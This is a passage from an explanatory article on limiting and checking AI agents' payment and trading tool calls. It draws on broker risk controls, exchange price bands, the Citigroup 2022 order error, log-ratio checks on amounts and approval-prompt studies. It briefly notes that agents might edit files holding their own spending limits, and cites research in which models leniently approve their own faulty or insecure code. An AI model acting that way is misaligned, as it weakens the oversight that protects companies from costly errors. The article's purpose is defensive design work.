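The products that can reach the most customers are therefore among the least likely to enforce a limit. Wang and Saxena picked the least popular projects to cover a variety of designs, so that group's high score doesn't mean that small projects are generally safer. A broker with an undocumented limit would also count as having none, and a broker may apply its usual checks to an order after it leaves the agent's interface.

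A limit works only if the code that handles each order or request calls it. The broker Webull's interface contains checks on the value and quantity of orders, but neither of the two routines that validate option orders calls them. FINRA describes brokers that similarly left certain types of order out of their controls. A developer can look for such gaps by sending an oversized request through every tool that can spend money, including tools newer than the limit.

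For options, existing limits often measure order size rather than possible loss. Thirteen of the 26 systems can reach an unlimited loss, typically by selling an option without holding anything to cover it, and four of those 13 cap order size. Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate the largest possible loss and limit it.

Robinhood puts each agent in a dedicated account with its own spending limits. This is a strong control because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad order. An agent with $1,000 in a separate account can't spend the $50,000 in the customer's main account. Wang and Saxena recommend that the limit also cover borrowed money and that the agent's account never draw on the main one. An automatic top-up would weaken the control in the same way, because if the account refills to $1,000 whenever it runs low, the balance limits each payment but not the total.

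Companies can make the same separation for payments with a prepaid card, or with a crypto wallet that holds only a small working balance. A wallet can also check a transfer against a spending policy before signing it. The policy works as a running limit only if every payment goes through that wallet and the agent can't edit the policy.

A signed payment mandate can also carry a limit. The customer signs a statement of what the agent may buy and for how much, and the business that receives the payment checks the signature. The signature proves that nobody has changed the amount, but it doesn't show how much of the allowance the agent has already used. Unless someone records each use, a mandate for "up to $500" could be used for 50 separate purchases.

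### Who sets the limits

The SEC gave brokers exclusive control of the financial limits because a customer with that power "would be policing itself". When clients send orders through a firm's systems, ESMA likewise requires the firm to have its own controls, separate from the clients', and allows only the firm to change them.

No tool call should be able to raise an agent's limits. This rule is easy to break by accident. A coding agent may have permission to edit the file that contains its own spending limit, or an agent with general access to a database may be able to change the table of recorded payments. Keeping the limits and the spending record under a login the agent doesn't have prevents both.

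ESMA's briefing calls for the trading, risk management and compliance departments to set limits together, with help from the technology department. Traders know which orders are normal, but they gain from generous limits. In a company that uses a refund agent, the customer service team may also prefer generous limits because they avoid delays, so somebody from finance should agree to the limits.

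American brokers must base a customer's threshold on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and document the decision. SEC staff say a broker should be ready to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold "meaningfully limits" the broker's exposure. Citigroup's thresholds, some of which were too high to be useful, would have been hard to defend in this way, as would a refund limit of $1 million for a shop that refunds $1,000 a day.

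### How limits go stale

A limit can become useless without any change to the software. A cap of ten tokens allows a transfer of $1,000 when a token costs $100, and $10,000 after the price rises tenfold. A cap in dollars avoids this problem but becomes too tight as a business grows, which encourages staff to raise it by a wide margin.

Temporary increases in limits are a common weakness. FINRA has found brokers that raised a threshold during the day without proper approval or without making sure it was later restored. An agent's software can require an end time for every increase. If a company raises its refund limit from $2,000 to $20,000 during a product recall, the limit should return to $2,000 automatically on a set date.

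Records of the limits also go out of date. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, examined a sample of firms that trade on their own account. According to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the weaknesses it found included outdated or incomplete documents, inconsistent records of tests, and uncertainty over who was responsible for trading controls.

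The annual review in the American rule is probably too infrequent for an agent whose model or tools change every few months. A new model may split work into more calls, or make calls in parallel that the old one made in sequence. ESMA similarly warns that a series of small adjustments to a trading system that uses AI can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. It makes sense to review the limits whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

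### Tighter limits without a useless agent

A tight limit can stop correct payments, but a company can estimate how often from its own records. Suppose that 50 of a shop's last 10,000 refunds were correctly issued for more than $500. A $500 cap would have wrongly blocked those 50, or one in 200 refunds. It would also stop a hundredfold error in any refund above $5 and a tenfold error in any refund above $50.

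Lowering the shop's cap to $200 would stop tenfold errors in refunds above $20. But if 600 of the 10,000 refunds were for more than $200, staff would have to handle 12 times as many false blocks. Whether the lower cap is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes tenfold errors, which nobody seems to have measured in deployed agents. A developer can at least run the agent for a few weeks and record which refunds the lower cap would have stopped, without enforcing it.

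A single cap for everything makes the choice harder than it has to be. The SEC rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach for brokers, and its rule calls for finer limits by sector or security where appropriate. For an agent, useful divisions are the tool, the payee and how easily the company can reverse the payment. A small company might choose these limits:

| Action | Limit per call | Limit in 24 hours |
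|---|---|---|
| Store credit that the company can withdraw | $500 | $3,000 |
| Refund to the card the customer used | $500, and no more than the customer paid | $2,000 |
| Bank transfer to an established supplier | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Bank transfer to a new payee | $100 | $200 |
| All actions together | | $12,000 |

A person would have to approve anything above these amounts. The agent could pay a regular printer's $480 invoice on its own, but it would need approval to pay $480 to a printer the company had never used. The limit on new payees is low because a bank transfer to a stranger can be very hard to recover. The limit for established suppliers is higher because the company can usually get an overpayment back from them or deduct it from the next bill.

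The last row is necessary because the separate daily limits add up to $15,200. The daily limit for new payees should also cover all of them together. If each new payee had its own $200 limit, an agent could send $200 to each of 50 strangers.

The software has to use the company's payment records to decide which row applies. If the agent instead supplies an argument such as `"established_supplier": true`, a mistake in that argument raises the limit from $100 to $5,000. Tiers also add numbers to maintain, and this table already contains nine amounts. A company with little time for upkeep may do better with one modest limit per call and one running limit, adding tiers only where false blocks become a nuisance.

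Even well-chosen tiers can let moderate errors through. The $5,000 limit applies to every established supplier, whatever that supplier normally charges. If the agent adds two zeros to the regular printer's $480 invoice, the $48,000 payment exceeds the limit, but if it adds only one, the $4,800 payment goes through.

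## Price bands and comparison with a reference value

A tool can catch a tenfold overpayment to the printer by comparing the payment with a reference value, such as the printer's usual bill of $480. American stock exchanges make the same kind of comparison when they use price bands. A price band is a range around a recent price, and no trade may take place outside it.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

The exchanges created their system, Limit Up-Limit Down, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of individual shares swung violently within one afternoon. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The formula appears in the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026):

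```text
price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)
```

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It stays in effect for at least 30 seconds, and the system replaces it only if the new average differs by at least 1%. The price bands are set a certain percentage above and below the reference price, and that percentage depends on the stock's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and the more actively traded exchange-traded products, such as index funds. Tier 2 contains nearly all other shares.

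| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

These percentages double for the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3. The committee made no substantive changes in 2025 and saw no need to recalibrate the bands.

For a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25, the bands are at $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose a trader willing to pay $25 types a maximum of $250. The order can't trade above $26.25, so the trader overpays by at most 5%. If the order buys every share on offer up to that price, the rest waits as a bid at the upper band, which starts a limit state. Trading in the stock then pauses for five minutes unless somebody sells to the trader or the trader cancels within 15 seconds.

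The bands move with the market price. If recent trades average $25.10, the reference stays at $25 because the change is only 0.4%. If they average $25.40, the reference moves and the bands become $24.13 and $26.67. A price can therefore change a lot in a day if it moves in small enough steps. The bands also don't limit quantity, so an order for 20,000 shares instead of 200 passes if its price is within them.

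In 2025 the exchanges recorded 97,195 limit states, about 389 per trading day, and 10,763 pauses, so roughly eight in nine limit states ended without a pause. The counts don't separate typing errors from genuine price moves, so we can't tell from them how many mistakes the bands stopped. Ordinary Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65% of the pauses but only 41% of the securities, even though their bands are twice as wide as those in Tier 1. A band that suits one stock or supplier can be too tight for another.

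### Two reference prices for overnight trading

Major US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so a reference price averaged over the last five minutes would often be based on very few trades, or none. The daytime system already has this weakness, since the old reference price stays in force if nobody has traded for five minutes, according to Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs*.

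The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the overnight bands, which stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They are based on two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. For a stock that closed at $25 and rose to $28 by 7:45 p.m. on evening news, the bands are $20 and $33.60. The exchanges wanted the 7:45 p.m. price included because the closing price can be out of date by the time overnight trading starts.

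Each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1. A $5 stock therefore has bands at $2 and $8, not the $4 and $6 that 20% alone would give. Trading doesn't pause automatically at night when a stock reaches a band, but the stock's main exchange may halt trading until the session ends.

### A broker's collar on a single order

A price collar is a price range that a broker applies to a single order. The broker takes a recent price, allows perhaps 5% on either side, and refuses or holds an order priced outside that range. A market order has no set price, so the broker can add a maximum or minimum price before sending it on.

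An exchange's price band applies to everyone and can pause all trading in a stock, so it has to be wide enough to allow for price moves caused by news. A collar delays only one order, so the broker can make it tighter. A check on an agent's tool call is closer to a collar, because there is no market to pause when an agent issues a refund.

On 3 June 2024, both kinds of protection had trouble with the same stock. The Consolidated Tape Association, which distributes the New York Stock Exchange's prices, said some price bands were wrong that morning, possibly because of a new software release (quoted in The Stack, 2024). At about 9:50 a.m., the price of Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell from about $622,000 to about $185 in seconds, and the exchange halted trading, according to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024).

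During the halt, some of the broker's clients entered market orders to buy, presumably hoping to pay $185. Trading resumed at $648,000, and over the next 98 seconds the price climbed as high as $741,971, which some clients paid. Fortune (2024) reports that the exchange cancelled all trades at or below $603,718.30 but refused to cancel the higher-priced ones. Interactive Brokers took over many of those and lost about $48 million.

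A 5% collar around the reopening price would have capped the purchase price at $680,400. A 5% collar around $185, the last price before the halt, would have capped it at $194.25, so none of the purchases would have gone through. But $185 was the wrong reference, and the same collar would have let someone sell a share worth more than $600,000 for $180.

### A log ratio for amounts without a market price

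Most tool arguments have no market price, and their correct values vary far more than a stock price does in five minutes. A printer can send a bill for $200 one month and $900 the next without anything being wrong. For such values it is convenient to measure distance in powers of ten:

```text
r = log10(new value / reference value)
stop the call if |r| > t
```

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, and t is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the reference for the printer is $480, a payment of $48,000 is 100 times too large and r is 2. A payment of $4.80 is 100 times too small and r is −2. With t at 1.5, the tool stops any payment more than about 32 times the reference or less than about a thirty-second of it, including the $4.80 payment, which a cap on size would miss.

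Common slips leave recognisable values of r:

| Slip | Factor | Size of r |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits swapped, as in 840 for 480 | 1.75 | 0.24 |
| Kilograms confused with pounds | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| One zero too many or too few | 10 | 1 |
| Minutes confused with seconds | 60 | 1.78 |
| Cents confused with dollars | 100 | 2 |
| Seconds confused with milliseconds | 1,000 | 3 |
| 6 decimal places confused with 18 in a token transfer | 1,000,000,000,000 | 12 |

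These values hold when the correct amount equals the reference. Otherwise, r also includes the ordinary variation in the correct amount. If the printer's bill is $100 this month and the agent pays $10,000, the slip contributes 2 and the small bill contributes −0.68, so r is 1.32 and the payment passes.

Statistics offices use the same comparison on survey answers, because businesses often report in pounds or kroner when the form asks for thousands. Lillegård's *Detection of 1000-error*, a program for Norway's statistics office, compares each answer with the revised figure from the previous period and flags it if the two differ by a factor of more than about 316 (r outside ±2.5). This limit lets through nearly all real changes in a business and still catches most thousandfold errors.

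Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) checks survey answers for thousandfold errors. In the example in ONS's *Thousand Pound Correction in Python*, the program assumes such an error if an answer is between 350 and 1,350 times the previous one. If a business reported 60,000 last time and 50,000,000 this time, the ratio is 833, so the program divides the new figure by 1,000. It then divides every other sum of money on the form by 1,000 without checking them individually. This is reasonable for a survey with thousands of forms. A payment tool shouldn't correct amounts this way, but a value of r near 2 helps a reviewer guess that the amount was given in cents.

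### Errors caught and correct calls stopped

A tighter threshold misses fewer errors but blocks more correct calls. If, for illustration, r for correct calls is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of correct amounts are between one third and three times the reference value.

A threshold of 1.5 is three standard deviations from the mean, and 0.27% of a normal distribution is farther out than that, so the tool stops 0.27% of correct calls. A hundredfold error moves the mean of r to 2. The threshold is now one standard deviation below the mean, and the tool catches the 84% of errors above it. Other errors and thresholds give these results:

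| Threshold t | Correct calls stopped | Tenfold errors caught | Hundredfold errors caught | Thousandfold errors caught | Kilogram–pound errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.6% | 50% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.27% | 16% | 84% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 0.006% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 0.05% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them contain a hundredfold error. With t at 1.5, the tool catches about eight of the ten but also stops about 27 correct calls, so more than three quarters of the calls it stops are correct. Lowering t to 1.0 catches nearly all ten errors but stops about 455 correct calls. Raising t to 2.0 catches five errors and stops almost no correct calls.

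Whether 27 false blocks are too many depends on how much staff time they take and how much loss the check prevents. If a staff member needs five minutes for each stopped call, the 35 stops take about three hours. One uncaught hundredfold error on a $480 bill sends out an extra $47,520, so the check is worth that time for payments of this size. It may not be worth it for an agent that sets reminder timers. If the agent makes only one such error in 10,000 calls, the check still produces 27 false blocks but catches less than one error on average.

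Reducing the spread of r helps much more than adjusting t. Suppose a better reference reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, so that two thirds of correct amounts are within a factor of about 1.6 of the reference. A threshold of 0.6 then stops the same 0.27% of correct calls but catches 98% of tenfold errors instead of 16%. It would stop the $4,800 payment if the printer's usual bill is $480, but it would still miss about 90% of errors that confuse kilograms with pounds.

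### Thresholds from past records

Real payments rarely fit a normal distribution well. If a supplier sends small monthly bills and one large annual bill, the amounts form two clusters, and the annual bill may fail the check every year. Unusually large but correct payments also tend to be more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the true rate of false blocks will probably exceed 0.27%. As with a size limit, a developer can count how many past payments a given threshold would have stopped.

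The US Census Bureau had the same problem when setting limits for ratios between survey answers. *Statistical Methods for Developing Ratio Edit Tolerances for Economic Data* compares several ways of deriving the limits from past data. One uses an average and standard deviation calculated without the most extreme values. Another uses quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The Bureau's researchers also transformed lopsided ratios to make them more symmetrical before setting limits, much as the logarithm does here.

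The quartile method is easy to apply to a single supplier. Suppose the middle half of the printer's past bills is between $398 and $631. The base-10 logarithms of these amounts are 2.6 and 2.8. A common rule allows one and a half times the 0.2 difference beyond each end of that range, giving limits of 2.3 and 3.1, or about $200 and $1,260. The $480 bill passes, but the $4,800 error is above the upper limit. One past overpayment would hardly move the quartiles, but it could inflate a standard deviation enough to let the next error through.

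Young and Mathew (2015) instead used tolerance intervals, which are ranges designed to contain a chosen share of future values with a chosen confidence. In their calculations for two standard distributions, these intervals balanced false alarms and missed errors better than the other methods. For an agent, the amount of history probably matters more than the choice of method, since five past bills are too few to learn much about the one bill in 200 that is unusually large.

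Small sums need a separate rule. If the usual postage charge is $4, a correct charge of $150 for a heavy parcel has an r of 1.57 and fails the check, although little money is at stake. A payment tool can avoid this by skipping the comparison when the difference is below a fixed sum, similar to the $3 minimum in the overnight price bands.

### The choice of reference value

The most useful reference is the one closest to the correct amount. For a bill, a developer may have several to choose from:

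| Reference | Spread around the correct amount | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Typical past payment to that payee | Wide | Log ratio with a threshold set from the records |
| Price and quantity on the purchase order | Small, from postage or tax | Difference of a few percent |
| Total in the supplier's electronic invoice | None | Equality |
| Amount the user typed into a form | None | Equality |

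If the company ordered 1,200 leaflets at 40 cents each, ordinary code can calculate the expected payment of $480. A payment of $840, with two digits swapped, is 75% too high and easy to stop by comparison with that figure. Almost any band based on past bills would let it through, because its log ratio r is only 0.24. The log ratio is mainly for cases where the expected payment can't be calculated from an order.

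The median of past payments is a safer reference than the mean. Suppose nine of the last ten payments to the printer were $480 and one was a mistaken $48,000. The mean is $5,232, so a second payment of $48,000 has an r of 0.96, and a check with a threshold of 1.5 would allow it. The median is still $480, which gives an r of 2, above the threshold. An average works for share prices because a heavily traded stock has many trades in five minutes and the bands keep extreme trades out of the calculation.

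Using only the most recent payment as the reference is worse. A mistaken payment of $4,800 has an r of 1 and passes. It then becomes the reference for the next month, when a payment of $48,000 also has an r of 1. Errors can grow this way, just as a share price can drift through its moving bands. Lillegård's program avoids this by comparing each answer with the previous period's figure as corrected by the statistics office. A company can do the same by adding a payment to the history only after someone has matched it to the invoice.

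A check that uses two reference values needs a rule for combining them. The overnight bands accept any price near either reference or between the two, which reduces false blocks when one reference is out of date. A payment tool can instead require the amount to be close to both the invoice and the payee's history. This stricter rule catches invoices that the supplier got wrong, but a person must then review every unusual bill.

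### A reference from outside the model

An `"expected_amount"` argument that the agent fills in alongside `"amount"` adds no information, because both numbers come from the same reading of the same page. If the agent misreads a German invoice for 1.234 euros (€1,234) as €1.23, it will write 1.23 in both fields, so r is 0 and the payment passes.

*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, traced how failures at one step led to failures at later ones. With GPT and Claude models, an early failure of observation often led to failures in reasoning, in tool calls and, most of all, in the final update to the system's state. If an agent records a reference value after such a misreading, the value will reflect the error, even if a different agent does the comparison.

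How the reference value reaches the check therefore matters as much as its source. The tool's code should use the record number to fetch the invoice total from the accounting system, or take the total from a structured field in the supplier's electronic invoice. If the invoice exists only as a scan, a separate text-recognition program can provide a reading partly independent of the agent's, though a smudged decimal point can cause errors in both.

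The agent can also pick the wrong record number. The check would then compare a wrong payment with a wrong invoice, and the two would match. Code can guard against this by requiring that the invoice still be unpaid and name the same payee as the call.

*MENTOR* (2026) checks tool calls against fixed rules drawn from a manual, which a program applies the same way every time. But another language model first converts the user's request and some of the tool outputs into the structured data that the rules need. If that model gets a figure wrong, a correct rule could give the wrong verdict. For amounts, reading the user's figure from a form field avoids this conversion.

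*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates how likely a tool call is to be wrong from the model's internal activity while it writes the call. If the estimate is high enough, the system can block the call or ask the user. The paper compares this with asking the same model three times and measuring how well the calls agree. Both methods can reveal that a model is uncertain, but neither adds information about the invoice, so a model that confidently misreads 1.234 will probably misread it all three times.

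### New payees, wide ranges and old figures

A new payee has no history to compare against. When a figure is missing, the ONS program uses a closely related one, and a payment tool can similarly use the purchase order or typical bills from comparable suppliers. If the ONS program has no usable figure, or the figure is zero, it neither detects nor corrects anything, and Lillegård's program also gives no verdict. This is sensible for a survey, because staff can look at the data later. A payment tool should hold the call for a person to review, because the money may be gone by the time anyone looks.

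Some payees send correct bills of very different sizes. If a wholesaler's bills range from $50 to $50,000, the standard deviation of r may be about 1, and the threshold has to rise to 3 to keep false blocks at 0.27%. The tool then catches only 16% of hundredfold errors. Splitting the history into groups, such as monthly deliveries and annual contracts, sometimes helps.

A reference can also go out of date. If a supplier doubles its prices, r shifts by only 0.3, which is within a loose band. But a token's price can change by a factor of ten, and an old exchange rate can distort every foreign payment. Each reference therefore needs a date and a maximum age, after which the tool treats it as missing. A recent reference can still be wrong, as the Berkshire episode shows, so a developer can also use the log ratio to compare each new reference with the previous one. A fall from $622,000 to $185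 gives an r of about −3.5, which should stop a program from using the new price until someone has confirmed it.

Any band wide enough to allow ordinary variation will miss small errors. With t at 1.5, an agent could pay double the amount of every bill, giving an r of 0.3, and almost never trigger the check. Only an exact reference or a tight running limit would help.

### Research on agents' numeric arguments

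Little published research seems to test this kind of comparison on the numbers in agents' tool calls. Related work has grown quickly in 2025 and 2026, but most of it covers other features of a call. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang et al., 2025) sorts agents' anomalies into kinds such as faulty reasoning, security breaches, poor communication and failure to stop. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for anomalous behaviour in execution traces, the records of an agent's actions and their results. A payment of $48,000 instead of $480 can appear at the usual point in a trace, so a check on the order of actions alone would miss it.

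*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a program that rejects any call that names a nonexistent tool or has arguments of the wrong type. This safeguard is easy to add, but both payments would pass it.

The most similar work is *StateMirror* (2026), which checks coding agents' actions before they run. It turns each action into conditions that must hold, then tests them against the files and settings with read-only commands. It doesn't use a language model for this, so the agent's error about a file can't influence the result. Its benchmark contains 2,508 actions, and human annotators labelled the wrong ones by comparing each action with the workspace as it stood beforehand. An equivalent for payments would compare amounts with invoices and account records, and need a similar collection of real calls with known errors.

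Products appear to be no more advanced. Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems and found that none cross-checks its market data, although an independent price is usually available for a listed option.

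## Hard blocks, warnings and confirmation

When a check finds a doubtful number, software can refuse the action or ask someone whether to go ahead. Citigroup's London securities firm had both kinds of control on 2 May 2022. A mistaken order triggered them, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares instead of the $58 million a trader had intended.

### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order management system accepted the size as a sum of money or as a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

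One field on the screen normally showed an order's value at the previous day's closing price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the digits the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one, according to the FCA.

A pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, with 18 visible at a time. The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that 65 of the messages were hard blocks and that the most relevant warning was at the bottom of the list. It came from a soft block of $100 million on the basket's total value, which the firm called its wave notional. Because no price was available, the message read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

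The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders. A final confirmation box then showed that the other 291 were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
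| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the error on a risk report and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after selling began. By then the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it had accepted, because it spread its sales over the day. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes. The firm lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million in addition to the Prudential Regulation Authority's fine.

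### Why the controls let the order through

Regulators already required the firm to have size limits, and it had several. Its New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, but its London desk had no such block. London's main hard block was a limit of $2 billion per stock, which allowed a basket of 349 stocks to total up to $698 billion.

After the error, the firm lowered the limit per stock to $250 million, which would still allow $87 billion in such a basket. It also extended New York's $4 billion limit on a basket's total value to London. That limit would have cancelled the whole order, but it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A tenfold error would have produced a $580 million basket and triggered only the soft block. A much lower hard block might have stopped correct orders, since the client's trade that morning was worth more than $1 billion. The desk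 therefore needed a working soft block to catch mistaken orders worth between $100 million and $4 billion.

The hard blocks that worked removed the offending orders and let the rest continue. But an order above the $2 billion limit for a single stock was worth more than 34 times the entire basket the trader wanted, which was strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong.

Another control suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day, this control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more.

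The algorithm also sent 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass them on. The desk's staff were searching the news for the reason the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

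The firm had earlier evidence that its traders ignored warnings. In November 2020, a faulty software update added price limits to a basket, and a trader on the same desk closed the pop-up that correctly warned of them. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

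Some supposedly hard blocks also worked like soft blocks, because traders could raise the limits themselves. On a separate system for quoting prices, traders changed the maximum order value about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases.

### Refusing when data are missing

Suppose an agent is meant to buy $500 of a fund that costs $250 a unit, but enters 500 as the quantity, making the order worth $125,000. The tool has a hard block on orders above $1,000 and calculates an order's value by multiplying the quantity by the latest price. If the price feed fails and the software substitutes a price of 1, the order appears to cost $500 and passes. If it substitutes −1, the order appears to cost −$500 and also passes.

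The simplest way to make the tool fail closed is to store a missing price as an empty value, so that the multiplication produces an error instead of a plausible number. Citigroup's trading algorithm similarly rejected seven orders worth $7 billion that same morning because of missing data and closed markets.

However, correct orders also stop when the feed fails. Using a recent stored price can reduce these false blocks and still catch the mistaken order. If yesterday's price was $240, that order appears to cost $120,000, far above the limit.

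Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often refusing doubtful actions would also block valid ones. A program checked 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, before they ran. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Two exact tests, which checked whether the named program existed and whether the command's syntax was valid, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from a third test, which compared the command's options with an incomplete list taken from help pages.

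Althoubi therefore lets the exact tests block a command, but the third test can only warn. A payment tool can likewise block a payment that exceeds the account balance or the invoice total, because it is definitely wrong, and only warn about one that exceeds the payee's usual amount, because it is only suspicious.

The command checker lets a command through if it has no list of options for the program. This default is a poor model for payments because a wrong payment usually goes through, whereas a wrong command option often produces an error that the agent can read.

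### Showing the consequence in money

A person asked to approve `issue_refund(amount=4200)` can't tell whether the amount is in dollars or cents. A better prompt would read, "Refund $4,200.00? The customer paid $42.00." The tool's code has to fetch the amount paid from the payment record and format both figures, because an agent that confused dollars with cents would probably describe its own call as a $42 refund.

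*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, approval prompts showed a command but not its effect. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better prompts help. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

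| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The requests came from email, document and purchasing tasks, so the rates may differ when the error is a wrong amount. Half of the requests were unsafe, and people who rarely meet an error would probably be less alert.

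Showing a correct total isn't always enough. The Citigroup trader approved a box that showed the number of orders and their value, $196 billion. A line comparing that value with the $100 million threshold would have been harder to overlook, although the trader might not have read it.

### Fewer warnings

Suppose an agent submits payments to 40 freelancers who normally receive $300 each, but enters the amounts in cents when the tool expects dollars. Each payment becomes $30,000. If the tool checks each payment separately, it produces 40 warnings, when it should produce one: "All 40 payments are about 100 times the usual amount. Total: $1,200,000. Usual total: $12,000." The reviewer can still open the list, but sees the total and the common cause first.

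Hospitals have measured what happens when warnings are frequent. Infusion pumps deliver drugs at a programmed rate, and many have both soft and hard limits. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All of them work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. The alert rates cover infusions that used the pumps' safety software:

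| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

The last column makes hard limits look better than they are. The analysis counted every hard-limit alert as a correction, even though a nurse could instead have turned off the safety software. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because staff often raise a dose on purpose.

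Nurses acted on soft alerts more often in a newborn unit where alerts were much rarer. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) found alerts on only about 4% of infusion starts. Nurses overrode 79% of the soft alerts for high doses, but cancelled or changed the infusion after the other 2,093. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose. The nurses may have paid more attention because alerts were rarer, although the drugs, patients and pumps also differed.

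Alerts in that unit were concentrated on a few patients, and in one month a single patient accounted for 75% of them. A payment tool can have the same problem with one supplier whose bills vary widely. Giving that supplier its own threshold removes many warnings without loosening the check for other suppliers.

Hard limits also stopped some deliberate actions. Of 20 hard stops that Melton and colleagues reviewed, five may have happened when nurses ran the pump fast to fill its tubing. If a hard block often stops legitimate work, people will look for a way around it, so a company needs an approved procedure for exceptions.

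### A hard block on the total

A hard block on any list totaling more than $50,000 would stop the $1.2 million list for the 40 freelancers, even if a reviewer had dismissed every warning.

This block should be the last test before the money moves, so it applies to the final amounts after any currency conversion. It also has to cover every path to the payment service. Citigroup had a hard block that compared orders with a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed the bank's trading algorithms. If it had covered the mistaken basket, it would have cancelled every order in it.

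### The same model as reviewer

With an agent, as tastytrade's confirmation tokens showed, the model that made the mistake may also be the one that answers the warning.

Models tend to judge their own actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to producing them. In the coding test, models rating code in a new conversation gave a randomly chosen working piece a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its code in the same response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code if they had just written it.

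Telling the model that it was the author had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from the action appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. A developer who uses the same model as a reviewer should therefore start a new conversation and present the payment there as a request to assess.

A new conversation adds no new facts, so the reviewer still needs the invoice, not the agent's summary of it. Asking the model to restate the amount is also a weak test, as the earlier comparison of answers across notations showed.

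### A second model

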